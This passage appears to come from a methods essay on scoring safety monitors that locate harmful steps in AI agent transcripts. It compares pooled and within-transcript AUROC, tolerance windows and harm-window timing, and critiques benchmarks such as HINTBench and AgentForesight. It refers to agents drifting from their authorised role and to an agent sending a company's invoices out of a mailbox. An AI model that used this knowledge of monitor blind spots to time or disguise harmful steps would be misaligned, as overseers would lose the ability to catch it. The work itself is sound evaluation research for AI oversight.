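Safe transcripts make this easier. A monitor could detect unsafe transcripts perfectly but give every step in them the same high score. The harmful steps would then tie with the ordinary steps of unsafe transcripts and score higher than every step of safe ones. If all transcripts have 12 steps and each unsafe one has a single harmful step, pooled AUROC is 0.76 with equal numbers of safe and unsafe transcripts, and 0.95 with nine safe transcripts for each unsafe one. Within-transcript AUROC is 0.5 in both cases. A probe like Sinha's, which had mostly learned to detect the presence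 of an attack, could therefore do well on pooled AUROC.

### Evidence from whole runs

The best evidence that this happens in practice concerns whole runs, not steps. Researchers who try to predict whether a run will fail often pool runs from tasks of very different difficulty, so a predictor can score well by recognising the hard tasks. Pooling runs across tasks is like pooling steps across transcripts.

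Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues illustrate this with two programming tasks that an agent attempted ten times each. It solved one task nine times and the other once. If a predictor scores each run by its task's failure rate, its AUROC is 0.90 over all 20 runs but 0.50 within each task, because all runs of the same task get the same score.

They then tested the same idea on 80,036 runs of a coding agent with three different models. They grouped the runs by task and model, and built a "difficulty oracle" that scores each run by its group's failure rate, without reading the run. Its AUROC was 0.945 pooled and 0.500 within task. Across the collections they studied, more than 99.93% of the pairs contained runs from different groups.

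The two figures for the oracle come from slightly different scores. For the pooled figure, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues left each run's own outcome out of its group's failure rate, so that the outcome could not help predict itself. Within a group, leaving out a failure lowers the rate, so every failed run would get a lower risk score than every successful one, and AUROC would be exactly 0. They therefore used the plain failure rate for the within-task figure.

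Predictors that used the run itself showed a smaller gap between pooled and within-task AUROC. On the same runs, a predictor given the first five turns had an AUROC of 0.686 pooled and 0.543 within task. After 20 turns, the figures were 0.746 and 0.653, though short runs had dropped out by then. On another collection of 67,074 runs, the within-task AUROC stayed between 0.494 and 0.501 from 2 to 20 turns, while the pooled AUROC was 0.66 to 0.67. The within-task figures are about chance, so the pooled figures alone would wrongly suggest that the predictor had learned something about how the runs were going.

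Bulut found a similar drop when reconstructing a published probe, which reads a model's activations after four tokens and predicts whether its answer will be correct. The pooled AUROC was 0.849, but the within-problem AUROC was not distinguishable from chance, at 0.496 when problems were weighted by their number of failures and 0.515 when they were weighted by pairs.

The pooled figure covers eight attempts at each of 128 problems, while the within-problem figures cover all 256 attempts at each of the 22 problems with enough successes and failures. The figures therefore differ in data as well as metric. But those 22 problems contain 94% of all failures, so the choice of problems probably doesn't explain the drop.

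A probe may also miss a signal because of how it was trained. Bulut removed each problem's average activation before training a new probe, so the probe could only use differences between attempts at the same problem. After 32 tokens, its within-problem AUROC was 0.556, which is weak but above the 0.5 expected by chance.

In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied how well a model's certainty about its next token predicts correct answers. For all 20 combinations of five models and four measures of certainty, certainty identified the questions a model tends to get right better than it identified the correct answers to a given question. They used different statistics for the two tasks, so the sizes of the gaps are only a rough guide.

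The same arithmetic applies to steps as to runs, but the size of the effect may differ. Tasks differ greatly in difficulty, and it is unclear whether the general level of risk scores differs as much between transcripts. This would be easy to check because almost every unsafe transcript already contains both harmful and ordinary steps, whereas comparing runs within a task requires several attempts at that task. Even so, evaluations that report both pooled and within-transcript AUROC for steps are hard to find.

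### ReCast's pooled scores

Jin and colleagues report a pooled step-level AUROC for ReCast. They compare every true step with every other candidate step across all failed runs of a benchmark. Each run has one true step, so λ is 1/N: 0.5% for the 182 runs of Who&When and 0.08% for the 1,251 test runs of Who&When Pro. Almost all the comparisons are therefore between steps from different runs. Jin and colleagues use these AUROCs to test whether scores separate true steps from others across runs, and Hit@k and MRR to measure the ranking within each run.

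The Who&When results suggest that differences between runs affect the pooled AUROC. ReCast's AUROC is 0.748 on the short runs and 0.792 on the long ones, but 0.814 when all runs are pooled. The pooled figure is a weighted average of these two figures and the AUROC for pairs with one step from a short run and one from a long run. Since the pooled figure is higher than both, the AUROC for the mixed pairs must be above 0.814. ReCast therefore separates a true step from an ordinary step more accurately when the two come from different kinds of run than when they come from the same kind.

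One possible reason is that ReCast gives higher scores to short runs in general. Short runs contribute 124 of the 182 true steps, and long runs probably contribute most of the ordinary steps, so this would raise the combined AUROC without improving localisation. The published results don't show whether this is the explanation. Pooling had no such effect on the Captain-Agent and Magentic-One runs, where the AUROCs were 0.783 and 0.728 separately and 0.758 together.

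ReCast's training also leaves the level of its scores partly undetermined. Its ranking loss compares each true step only with the other steps of the same run, so adding 10 to every score in a run would not change the loss. Other parts of the training compare steps from different runs, but they act on the vectors from which ReCast computes the scores, not on the scores.

AUROC and Hit@1 can also rank versions of ReCast differently. On the long Who&When runs, the version built on a 0.8-billion-parameter model has a slightly higher AUROC than the 27-billion version (0.800 against 0.792) but a lower Hit@1 (30.5% against 33.3%). On the Magentic-One runs, the 27-billion version has the highest AUROC of three sizes but the lowest Hit@1. These differences are small compared with the variation between training runs, so they are weak evidence about the effect of model size, but they show that neither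 metric can replace the other.

### Averaging over transcripts

Two common ways to average within-transcript AUROC are to weight every transcript equally and to weight each by its number of pairs. Suppose a monitor has an AUROC of 1 on a 5-step transcript and 0.5 on a 101-step transcript, each with one true step. The equal-weight average is 0.75. The transcripts have 4 and 100 pairs, so the pair-weighted average is (4 + 50)/104 = 0.52.

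Decomposing pooled AUROC requires pair weights. For most other purposes, equal weights are easier to defend, because a reviewer investigates one transcript at a time and a long transcript is not necessarily a more important incident. The drawback of equal weights is that AUROC is noisy for very short transcripts, and with two steps it can only be 0, 0.5 or 1.

F1 can also be pooled or computed within transcripts. *SCOPE* (2026), which trains agents with feedback on critical steps, reports both a micro-F1, which pools the steps of all transcripts before counting errors, and a macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores of individual transcripts.

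Within-transcript AUROC is undefined for safe transcripts, which have no harmful steps, and for transcripts in which every candidate step is harmful, which have no ordinary steps. A monitor could give the maximum score to every step of every safe transcript without lowering this metric, so the metric has to be reported with a measure of detection.

Leaving out transcripts can itself change a comparison. In an example from outside AI agents, *When Does Exercise-Specific Joint Selection Help?* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a classifier judges physical exercises better when it sees only the relevant joints. With logistic regression, selecting joints raised the pooled AUROC by 0.027, but by only 0.005 on the repetitions that also allowed a within-person comparison. The within-person AUROC changed by −0.007 with equal weights and −0.018 with pair weights. These differences are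 small enough to be noise, but the example shows why an evaluator who compares pooled and within-transcript AUROC should compute both on the same unsafe transcripts.

The same study checked whether each metric depends on the level of the scores. The researchers had trained a separate model for each of ten groups of data, and they added a different constant to each model's scores. The pooled AUROCs changed, while the within-person AUROCs stayed exactly the same. Changing a monitor's prompt halfway through a benchmark could have a similar effect on step scores.

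To judge whether a within-transcript AUROC is above chance, one needs to know how much it varies for random scores. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues give the standard deviation for pair weights as

√(Σ p_i n_i (p_i + n_i + 1) / 12) / Σ p_i n_i.

For 100 transcripts of 12 steps with one true step each, this standard deviation is 0.031, so an AUROC of 0.56 is about two standard deviations above chance. Making every transcript ten times as long would reduce the standard deviation only to 0.029, so adding transcripts helps much more than lengthening them.

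### Labels copied from the transcript to its steps

Some datasets only label whole transcripts as safe or unsafe. Copying that label to every step gives all steps of a transcript the same label, so there are no pairs within transcripts to compare and λ is 0. A step-level AUROC computed from these labels is a pooled AUROC that doesn't measure localisation.

Copied labels can even lower the AUROC of a monitor that locates harmful steps well. Suppose an unsafe transcript has 12 steps, 6 of them harmful, and a safe one also has 12 steps. A perfect monitor scores the harmful steps at 9 and all others at 1. With the correct labels, its AUROC is 1. With copied labels, the 6 harmless steps of the unsafe transcript become positives that tie with the steps of the safe one, and AUROC falls to 0.75. A monitor that scored every step of the unsafe transcript at 9 and every step of the safe one at 1 would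 get 1 with copied labels. In general, the perfect monitor's AUROC with copied labels is (1 + h)/2, where h is the harmful share of the steps in unsafe transcripts, so it is 0.54 if one step in 12 is harmful.

Copied labels can also distort a comparison between step scores and transcript scores. *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (He, Wang and Zhang, 2026) tested whether single steps reveal that an agent has drifted from its task. The agents used only legitimate tools, so individual steps could look benign. The best of nine measures had an AUROC of 0.735. A language model then rated how far each transcript departed from the agent's authorised role, its goal and the available evidence, and the step with the largest deviation represented the whole transcript. The AUROC for separating drifting from benign transcripts was 0.975 to 0.989, depending on the model.

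They conclude that step-level measures miss drift because it is a property of the whole run so far. That may well be true, but an AUROC over steps and an AUROC over transcripts are not directly comparable. If the steps before the drift were given their transcript's label, the step-level AUROC would be too low. The perfect monitor in the example above has an AUROC of only 0.75 on steps with copied labels, although its highest score in each transcript separates the two transcripts perfectly. A fair test would compare both kinds of score on whole transcripts, or on steps where the onset of drift is labelled.

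### Scores that rise with the step number

A monitor's scores may rise during a run for reasons that have little to do with locating the harm. For example, its rubric may reserve the highest scores for completed harm, or it may assign higher scores as the transcript gets longer. If the labelled steps tend to come late, such a monitor will have a high within-transcript AUROC.

A score equal to the step number has an AUROC of (t − 1)/(T − 1) when the one true step is at position t of T. On the mailbox transcript, this is 0.64 for step 8 and 0.27 for step 4. Reversing the score, so that earlier steps get higher scores, gives 0.73 for step 4. That is not far below monitor B's 0.77 and monitor A's 0.82, although the reversed step number uses no information about what the agent did.

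Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, found that always naming the last step was correct for 67% to 96% of failed runs in their data. Using the step number as the risk score gives an AUROC of 1 in every run where the last step is the true one, so its average AUROC, with runs weighted equally, would be at least 0.67 to 0.96.

The labels explain most of this. In many of these runs the agent gave up, so no single action caused the failure, and the labelling rule marked the point where the agent stopped trying. Replaying the runs confirmed a decisive step in only 66 of 596 failures. On those failures, naming the last step was hardly better than guessing.

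Naagarajan and Streif recommend subtracting from the score's accuracy that of the best rule that uses only position, chosen from always first, always middle and always last. They choose the rule on a random half of the runs, measure its accuracy on the other half, and average over many such splits, so that the rule is not tested on the data used to choose it. The same procedure works for AUROC, with the step number and its reverse as the rules. An evaluator with safe transcripts can also compare each harmful step with safe steps at the same position. This removes the effect of position, but because it compares different transcripts, differences in their general score level affect the result again.

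When the onset is the only positive, scores that rise after it can also lower AUROC. In *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, Do, Fang and colleagues (2026) describe a run in which an agent clicks the wrong link at step 12 and spends later steps trying to recover. The failed recoveries look worse than the click, so a monitor that judges each step separately tends to choose a later step. They call this downstream contamination.

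Their remedy is to pass some of the suspicion back. The corrected score of step i is

S_i + γB_i,

where S_i is the original score and γ is a number between 0 and 1. B_i is the average score of the later steps, weighted by how much attention a language model pays to step i when it reads each of them. An early mistake therefore gains if suspicious later steps depend on it. Do and colleagues report that this correction improves accuracy, but it requires the later steps, so it suits an audit better than live monitoring.

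### Precision and recall when harmful steps are rare

AUROC can be high even when most alarms are false. Suppose 100 unsafe transcripts have 12 steps each, one of them harmful, and at its threshold a monitor flags 80 of the 100 harmful steps and 5% of the ordinary ones. It raises 55 false alarms, so its precision is 80/135 = 0.59. Adding 900 safe transcripts of the same length, whose steps have the same score distribution as the ordinary steps, does not change AUROC, but it raises the number of false alarms to 595 and lowers precision to 0.12.

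The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) reflects this drop. Jin and colleagues compute it by lowering the threshold through each distinct score and adding up

AUPRC = Σ (R_j − R_{j−1}) × P_j,

where P_j and R_j are precision and recall at the j-th threshold and R_0 = 0. For random scores on a large benchmark, AUPRC is about equal to the share of steps that are harmful.

If step 4 is the true step of the mailbox transcript, recall jumps from 0 to 1 when the threshold reaches that step's score. At that threshold, monitor A has flagged three steps and monitor B has flagged six, so their AUPRCs are 1/3 and 1/6. This formula ranks the true step last among tied steps, so it penalizes monitors like B more than AUROC does. If every step in the harmful span counts as a positive, the AUPRC is 0.94 for A and 1 for B.

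ReCast's results show how far AUROC and AUPRC can diverge. On the Captain-Agent and Magentic-One runs together, it has an AUROC of 0.76 but an AUPRC of only 0.21. These runs average 25.1 candidate steps, so about 4% of steps are true steps, and an AUPRC of 0.21 is roughly five times the chance level. On AFTraj-2K, where about 10.5% of steps are true steps, ReCast has an AUROC of 0.98 and an AUPRC of 0.91. The higher share of true steps explains only a small part of the increase in AUPRC.

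AUPRC also has a pooled and a within-transcript version. In a transcript with one true step and no tied scores, AUPRC equals the reciprocal rank, so its average over transcripts is the MRR. Jin and colleagues therefore report both versions, calling the within-transcript version MRR. On the long Who&When runs, ReCast's MRR is 0.44 and its pooled AUPRC is 0.22. On the short runs, the figures are 0.63 and 0.39.

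Part of each gap is an artefact of MRR's higher chance level. On transcripts of 12 steps, chance is 0.26 for MRR and about 0.08 for pooled AUPRC. The rest of the gap may come from scores that are not comparable between runs. In the earlier example with harmful steps at 3 and 9, MRR is 1 but pooled AUPRC is 0.59, because nine ordinary steps score above one of the two harmful steps.

### One threshold for all transcripts

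Pooled AUROC is the right version when one threshold applies to all transcripts, as in a live monitor that stops any agent whose score reaches 7. In the example with harmful steps scored 3 and 9, a threshold of 3 catches both but also flags all nine ordinary steps of one transcript. Any threshold above 5 avoids these false alarms but misses the harmful step scored 3. This problem lowers the pooled AUROC to 0.75 but leaves the within-transcript AUROC at 1. For this use, the benchmark should contain safe and unsafe transcripts in roughly the proportions expected in deployment, because the mix affects the pooled AUROC.

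Within-transcript AUROC suits a reviewer who already knows a transcript is unsafe and wants to know where to look. The reviewer reads the steps in order of score, so the general level of the scores doesn't matter.

In that example, subtracting each transcript's average score would raise pooled AUROC from 0.75 to 1. However, the average is not known until the run ends. Subtracting it also removes the difference between a transcript in which every step looks dangerous and one in which none does, so the adjusted scores are less useful for detection.

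Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues draw a similar distinction for whole runs. Knowing which tasks are hard helps decide where to use computing time, but stopping a run early requires knowing how that run is going. When they replayed recorded runs under a fixed budget, stopping runs early helped only if the within-task AUROC reached about 0.84 to 0.93, while early monitors reached 0.50 to 0.55. Those thresholds depend on how heavily computing and lost successes are weighted, so they don't apply to safety monitors, for which a missed harm may be far worse than a stopped run.

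Even pooled AUROC gives little information about when a score will cross a threshold. In *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes*, Cheung, Veeraraghavan and colleagues (2026) score the steps of a model's reasoning and keep every step before the first one that scores above a threshold. They set the threshold so that the kept steps contain an error at most 5% of the time. Across six datasets, they found cases in which the scoring method with the higher step-level AUROC kept less of the reasoning.

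This can happen because AUROC doesn't depend on the order of the steps. If a trace has ten correct steps, a false alarm at step 2 leaves only the one step before it, while a false alarm at step 10 leaves nine. Both have the same effect on AUROC if their scores are the same. The same problem arises with a monitor that stops an agent at its first alarm, so evaluating it also requires a metric that depends on the alarm's position.

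## Tolerance windows and distance from the onset

Under exact matching, a monitor that predicts step 5 when the labeled onset is step 4 gets no more credit than one that predicts step 12. A tolerance window accepts any prediction within a fixed number of steps of the onset, while a step distance measures how far off the prediction was. The usual reason for tolerance is label noise. Chen and colleagues found that experts who label independently often choose different steps. However, a tolerance window also makes lucky guesses much more likely.

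### Three ways to measure a near miss

Let o_i be the labelled onset in transcript i and a_i the step that the monitor predicts, which can be its named step or its first alarm. The signed distance is d_i = a_i − o_i, so it is negative for an early prediction and positive for a late one. Over n unsafe transcripts,

accuracy within δ steps = (1/n) Σ 1[|d_i| ≤ δ],

mean absolute distance = (1/n) Σ |d_i|,

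mean signed distance = (1/n) Σ d_i.

The table shows these measures for the mailbox transcript, based on the monitors' first alarms and a window of three steps on either side of the onset. The last two rows don't depend on what the agent did.

| Prediction | Distance from first commitment (step 4) | Within ±3 | Distance from overt harmful action (step 8) | Within ±3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor A, step 8 | +4 | no | 0 | yes |
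| Monitor B, step 4 | 0 | yes | −4 | no |
| Always step 6 | +2 | yes | −2 | yes |
| Random step | +2.5 on average | 58% of the time | −1.5 on average | 58% of the time |

Even with this generous window, each monitor is wrong under one of the two definitions. The rule that always names step 6 is correct under both, even though the agent only opens the invoices at that step and neither definition places the onset there. A window of ±4 would count both monitors as correct under both definitions, so the results would not show the difference between them.

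The signed and absolute distances are worth reporting together. A monitor that is four steps late on one transcript and four steps early on another has a mean signed distance of 0 but a mean absolute distance of 4. The signed distance also helps expose systematic errors. If a monitor is exactly one step late on nearly every transcript, it may be counting steps from 1 while the labels count from 0, or flagging the tool call while the labels mark the announcement before it.

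### The chance level of a window

A window of δ steps on either side of the onset contains 2δ + 1 steps. A random guess is equally likely to be any of the T candidate steps, so it falls inside the window with probability

(2δ + 1) / T.

For ±3 and 12 steps, this is 7/12 = 0.58. The formula holds only if the whole window fits inside the transcript. Near the ends, the chance level is

[min(T, o + δ) − max(1, o − δ) + 1] / T,

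which gives 4/12 = 0.33 when the onset is at step 1.

If the onset is equally likely to be at any step, the average chance level is (2δ + 1)/T − δ(δ + 1)/T², provided δ is no larger than T. This is 0.50 in the example. Always naming step 6 would score higher, at 0.58, because the window around step 6 fits entirely within the transcript. Under exact matching, both strategies would score 1/12. A tolerance window therefore rewards a monitor for naming steps near the middle when it is unsure.

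Step distances have a chance level too. If the onset and the guess are both random, the average distance between them is about a third of the transcript's length, which is 4 steps for a transcript of 12 and 20 for one of 60. A few long transcripts can therefore dominate the mean absolute distance in a benchmark with transcripts of different lengths.

### How the ranking changed on Who&When

Zhang, Yin and colleagues measured accuracy at several tolerances on the long runs of Who&When. They compared three ways of asking GPT-4o for the decisive error. The model either read the whole transcript at once, read it step by step and stopped at the first mistake it noticed, or repeatedly chose which half contained the mistake (binary search).

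| Accuracy, % | Exact | ±1 | ±2 | ±3 | ±4 | ±5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole transcript at once | 4.4 | 12.1 | 19.8 | 30.2 | 37.1 | 43.1 |
| Step by step | 7.9 | 14.7 | 16.4 | 18.1 | 31.9 | 33.6 |
| Binary search | 6.9 | 13.8 | 19.0 | 22.4 | 31.9 | 36.2 |
| Upper limit of the chance level | 4.2 | 12.5 | 20.8 | 29.1 | 37.4 | 45.8 |

Reading step by step is best with exact matching and at ±1, but reading the whole transcript is best from ±2 onwards. The figures average two tests of 58 runs each, one with the correct answer to the task and one without. Out of 116 predictions, the best and worst methods differ by only three at ±1 and four at ±2, but by 14 at ±3.

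Zhang, Yin and colleagues conclude that tolerance makes methods that read more context competitive. They report a random accuracy of 4.2% for exact matching, but no chance level with tolerance. A window of ±δ multiplies the chance of a correct guess by at most 2δ + 1, so the last row of the table gives 4.2% × (2δ + 1) as an upper limit. The true chance level is somewhat lower because some windows run past the ends of the transcript.

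The accuracy of reading the whole transcript stays within three percentage points of this limit at every tolerance, so random guessing would also gain most of the rise from 4% to 43% as the window widens. Reading step by step reaches 18% at ±3, well below the limit of 29%. This may be because it stops at the first apparent mistake and so tends to name early steps, which have fewer possible onsets within the window.

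In the table, the accuracy of reading step by step rises from 18% at ±3 to 32% at ±4, a jump that is hard to explain. It means that about 16 of the 116 predictions were exactly four steps from the label, while only two were exactly three steps away. The method would look considerably less accurate in a paper that reported only ±3 than in one that reported only ±4.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues excluded the short runs of Who&When, which have at most ten steps, because tolerance would inflate the scores on them. They were right to, since a random guess in a ten-step run falls within ±5 of the onset 60% to 100% of the time, depending on where the onset is. But the same problem affects some of the data they kept, because the shortest of the long runs have only 5 to 17 steps. In a five-step run, every possible prediction is within ±4 of the onset.

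### One-to-one matching with several true steps

When a transcript has several true steps, the evaluator must decide which flagged step counts for which true step. Under the simplest rule, a flagged step is correct if any true step is within δ, and a true step is found if any flagged step is within δ. Several flags near one true step then all count as correct, and one flag can count as finding several true steps. One-to-one matching prevents this by pairing each flagged step with at most one true step and each true step with at most one flagged step. Unpaired flags are false positives, and unpaired true steps are misses.

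Suppose the true steps in the mailbox transcript are the commitment at step 4 and the sending at step 8, and the tolerance window is ±3. At threshold 7, monitor A flags steps 8 and 9, and monitor B flags steps 4 to 9.

| Rule | Monitor | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any nearby step counts | A | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Any nearby step counts | B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One-to-one matching | A | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
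| One-to-one matching | B | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

One-to-one matching removes monitor B's advantage, because four of its six flags have no true step left to match. This is fair if the labels mark two separate events, but not if they were meant to describe one continuous harmful span, because then all six flags are on harmful steps.

How flags are paired with true steps can also change the score. If the true steps are 4 and 8 and a monitor flags steps 1 and 5, pairing the closest steps first matches flag 5 with step 4 and leaves flag 1 too far from step 8 to match. Pairing flag 1 with step 4 and flag 5 with step 8 gives two matches. Going through the true steps in order and giving each one the earliest unused flag within its window produces the largest number of matches.

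Wang and colleagues use one-to-one matching with a window of ±3 steps on HINTBench, whose transcripts average 24 steps. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached a macro-F1 of 80.3 out of 100 for detecting unsafe transcripts in the synthetic part of the benchmark, but its strict F1 for fine-grained localisation was only 36.1. The strict score also requires the monitor to name the correct risk type out of twelve. On location alone, Sonnet 4.6 scored 58.2, so about half of the drop from 80.3 to 36.1 comes from naming the type.

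Some of those type errors are debatable, because each risky step has one correct type even when a second would also be reasonable. Annotators followed a fixed order of priority in such cases, but the models' prompt did not include the complete order. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the strict score partly measures whether a model reproduces this convention.

The ±3 window is also narrower than it sounds, because its seven messages usually include only three actions, the labelled one and those just before and after it. HINTBench numbers every message, and the agent's actions usually alternate with tool results.

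A monitor could score well without reading the transcripts. For example, a rule could name messages 4, 11 and 18 in all 536 synthetic transcripts, including the 136 safe ones. If every transcript had 24 messages and each of the 400 risky ones had two risky steps at random positions, this rule would find 76% of the risky steps, with a precision of 38% and an F1 of about 51. This estimate is rough, because the actual transcripts vary in length and their risky steps are not placed at random, but it suggests that a location score of 58 is much closer to chance than it appears.

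### Distance when the monitor stays silent

When a monitor never raises an alarm on a transcript, there is no distance from the onset to measure. If the alarm threshold in the mailbox transcript were 8 instead of 7, monitor B would raise no alarm, and its average distance would exclude that transcript. A monitor can therefore seem precise because it raises few alarms.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentForesight*, train a model with 7 billion parameters to audit a run in progress. At every step, the auditor either lets the run continue or raises an alarm and names the step where the decisive error occurred. They report two metrics. Exact-step F1 is the F1 score when only the exact step counts as correct. Absolute step shift is the mean absolute distance between the named step and the true one, over the unsafe runs with an alarm.

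Their results show that the shift can be misleading on its own. On web-search and question-answering tasks, the baseline AgentDebug-7B had a smaller shift than DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 1.00 against 1.31, but a much lower exact-step F1, 2.8 against 41.8. On maths problems, a version of the auditor trained with only the second of its two training stages had a shift of 0.03, against 0.96 for the full version, but its F1 was lower, at 63.6 against 77.4. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues attribute the shift of 0.03 to the partly trained version raising very few alarms.

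The shift is also a poor measure of how quickly an auditor raises the alarm, because it is calculated from the step the auditor names, not the step at which it raises the alarm. An auditor that raises the alarm at step 10 and correctly names step 4 has a shift of 0, although its alarm came six steps after the error.

The definition of F1 matters just as much. The written formula computes precision over unsafe runs only, so false alarms on safe runs would not lower F1, but the reported results imply that they do. The auditor named the exact step in 97 of 163 unsafe runs and a wrong step in 28, and it raised false alarms on 4 of 169 safe runs. The written formula gives an F1 of 67.4, but the paper reports 66.4, which is the result if the four false alarms count against precision.

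The choice makes a large difference for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which raised false alarms on 73 safe runs. Its reported F1 is 46.6, but the written formula would give about 57.7. That would cut the auditor's lead from 20 points to 10, so half of the reported lead comes from raising fewer false alarms on safe runs, which is valuable but is not localisation. DeepSeek-V4-Pro also raised an alarm on more of the unsafe runs (about 142, against 125 for the auditor), so the two shifts of 1.77 and 0.59 are averages over different sets of runs.

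A similar problem probably affects the paper's results on Who&When. The paper reports a step accuracy of 57.7% for the auditor, 38.1% for GPT-4.1 and 37.2% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. These percentages cannot all come from the same number of runs. The simplest fractions that fit are 15 of 26, 8 of 21 and 16 of 43, which suggests that each model's accuracy covers only the runs on which it raised an alarm. If so, the auditor may have found no more errors than DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and its higher accuracy would come from raising fewer alarms.

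Means are also sensitive to a few large misses. On its own test set, the auditor picked the wrong step in 28 of the 125 runs with an alarm, and 21 of those were off by one. Since the average shift across the 125 runs was 0.59 steps, the other seven must have missed by about 7.5 steps on average, which is about 70% of the total distance. The median distance is 0. Reporting the median, or the shares of runs that are exact, off by one and further off, would describe this auditor better than the mean does.

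An evaluator can include silent transcripts in a distance measure by assigning each one the largest distance possible in that transcript. This is simple but arbitrary, since it treats silence as equal to the worst possible guess. Accuracy within δ avoids the problem because it counts a silent transcript as a miss at every δ.

### Should early and late predictions score the same?

Instead of accepting or rejecting a prediction outright, Sun and colleagues reduce the credit gradually. On MobileRisk, their benchmark of phone agents, an unsafe run with an alarm scores

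max(0, 1 − |d| / B), with B = 3.

An exact prediction scores 1, a prediction one step off scores 0.67, one two steps off scores 0.33, and anything further away scores 0. A missed unsafe run also scores 0. A safe run scores 1 if the monitor raises no alarm and 0 if it raises one. The final score is the average over all runs, multiplied by 100.

When the onset is not near either end of a transcript, a random guess scores B/T on average. For 12 steps this is 0.25, the same as for a plain window of ±1. Most MobileRisk runs have 5 to 12 steps, and at the most common length, seven, a random guess can average up to 0.43.

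The score also mixes detection with localisation. Half of the 204 runs are safe, so a monitor that never raised an alarm would score 50. The best score Sun and colleagues report is 31.4, for OS-Sentinel with Claude 4.5 Sonnet, so every method they tested did worse than that monitor would. The published score does not show how much of this is due to false alarms and how much to naming the wrong step, but separate scores for safe and unsafe runs would.

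Zhang, Li and Chen also object in *MobileGrail* that the score penalises early and late predictions equally, although only a late one comes after the harm. Sun and colleagues chose this symmetry deliberately. If the onset in the mailbox transcript is step 8, when the agent sends the invoices, alarms at steps 6 and 10 both score 0.33. Only the alarm at step 6 could keep the invoices in the company, because they have already left by step 10.

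The objection is right about monitors meant to stop the agent, but it assumes that the label marks the harm, and some of MobileRisk's labels come several steps earlier. In the run where the agent disables the screen lock, the label is on step 8 and the agent confirms the deletion at step 13. An alarm at step 12 would be four steps late and score 0, although it could still prevent the deletion. With such labels, the score can penalize alarms that come in time to prevent the harm, which is a separate problem from being too lenient on alarms that come too late.

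Early alarms can also do harm because they can stop benign runs, and Zhang, Li and Chen count premature interventions against a guardrail in their evaluation. The solution is to set different limits before and after the onset, or to use a harm window, while still penalizing alarms that come too early.

Treating early and late errors equally is much easier to justify when a reviewer reads a finished transcript. A reviewer who opens the named step and then checks its neighbours finds an onset two steps earlier about as quickly as one two steps later. A symmetric distance can therefore be a fair measure for an audit but a poor one for a live monitor.

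### Choosing the width

The chance level of a fixed window depends on the transcript's length, so some evaluators may prefer a window that grows with the transcript. If δ is a tenth of the number of steps, rounded down, the chance level stays near 0.2 for long transcripts.

| Steps in the transcript | Chance level of ±3 | δ at one tenth of the length | Chance level at one tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
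| 9 | 0.78 | 0 | 0.11 |
| 12 | 0.58 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 60 | 0.12 | 6 | 0.22 |
| 130 | 0.05 | 13 | 0.21 |

Scaling makes transcripts of different lengths easier to compare, but it has two drawbacks. In short transcripts, rounding makes the chance level jump from 0.11 at nine steps to 0.30 at ten. In long ones, the window becomes too wide to be useful to a reviewer. A prediction 13 steps off in a 130-step transcript counts as correct, but the reviewer may have to read up to 27 steps to find the onset. A fixed window is better when the tolerance represents reading effort or disagreement between annotators, as neither necessarily grows in proportion to length. On a sample of MobileRisk runs, for instance, two annotators' labels differed by 0.41 steps on average, which would justify a window of ±1 but hardly one of ±3.

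Plotting accuracy against δ avoids choosing a single width. The curve starts at the exact-match accuracy and rises until it reaches the share of unsafe transcripts with an alarm. For the auditor that Zhang, Zhu and colleagues trained, it starts at 59.5%, reaches 72.4% at ±1 and levels off at 76.7%. If every transcript has a prediction, the mean absolute distance is the sum of 1 − accuracy over δ = 0, 1, 2 and so on, so the curve also shows whether a few large misses cause most of the distance.

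The same plot should include a chance curve, which at each δ is the number of candidate steps inside a transcript's window divided by the transcript's length, averaged over transcripts. On AFTraj-2K, the source of the auditor's test runs, a random guess is exactly right about 11% of the time, so it is within one step at most about 33% of the time. The auditor's advantage over chance is therefore about 49 percentage points with exact matching but could be as small as 39 at ±1, even though its accuracy is higher there. A third curve, for the best rule that always picks the same relative position, would show how much of the remaining advantage a monitor could get just by guessing near the middle.

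## Whether the first alarm falls inside the harm window

If the first alarm stops the agent, its timing determines whether the monitor prevents the harm. Pramod and colleagues check whether this alarm falls inside the harm window, which starts when the agent first commits to the harmful goal and ends when the agent carries it out. In the mailbox transcript, the window covers steps 4 to 8. Unlike a fixed tolerance window, the harm window varies in width with how long the agent took to carry out its plan.

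### Early, timed and late alarms

Let t* be the position of the first alarm, E the first commitment and O_exec the execution. The alarm is early if t* < E, timed if E ≤ t* ≤ O_exec, and late if t* > O_exec. As shares of all unsafe transcripts, the three groups add up to recall:

recall = early + timed + late.

Window credit equals the timed share, so it counts only first alarms that fall inside the harm window. An earlier alarm gets no credit, even though it would prevent the harm, because a monitor that interrupts agents before they have done anything wrong makes them less useful.

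A lenient threshold can turn some missed transcripts into timed ones, but it also causes false alarms on safe transcripts. Pramod and colleagues therefore look for the threshold that achieves

the highest P(E ≤ t* ≤ O_exec | unsafe), subject to P(t* < ∞ | safe) ≤ 0.1.

The monitor may raise an alarm on at most 10% of safe transcripts. Some monitors have no threshold that meets this cap. For example, if a monitor gives its maximum score to a step in 15% of safe transcripts, even the strictest threshold produces false alarms on those transcripts.

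The threshold affects timing as well as recall, as the mailbox transcript shows.

| Threshold | Monitor A's first alarm | Monitor B's first alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | step 3, early | step 3, early |
| 5 | step 4, timed | step 3, early |
| 7 | step 8, timed | step 4, timed |
| 8 | step 8, timed | none |

As the threshold rises, recall can only fall or stay the same. Window credit can also rise, because a higher threshold may remove an alarm that came too early and leave one inside the harm window as the first. Monitor B, for example, gets credit at a threshold of 7 but not at 5 or 8.

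At the usual threshold of 7, both monitors get full credit, although B stops the agent before it has looked for the invoices and A stops it only when it sends them. If the window closed at step 6, two steps after the first commitment, only B would get credit.

### Results on the misuse benchmark

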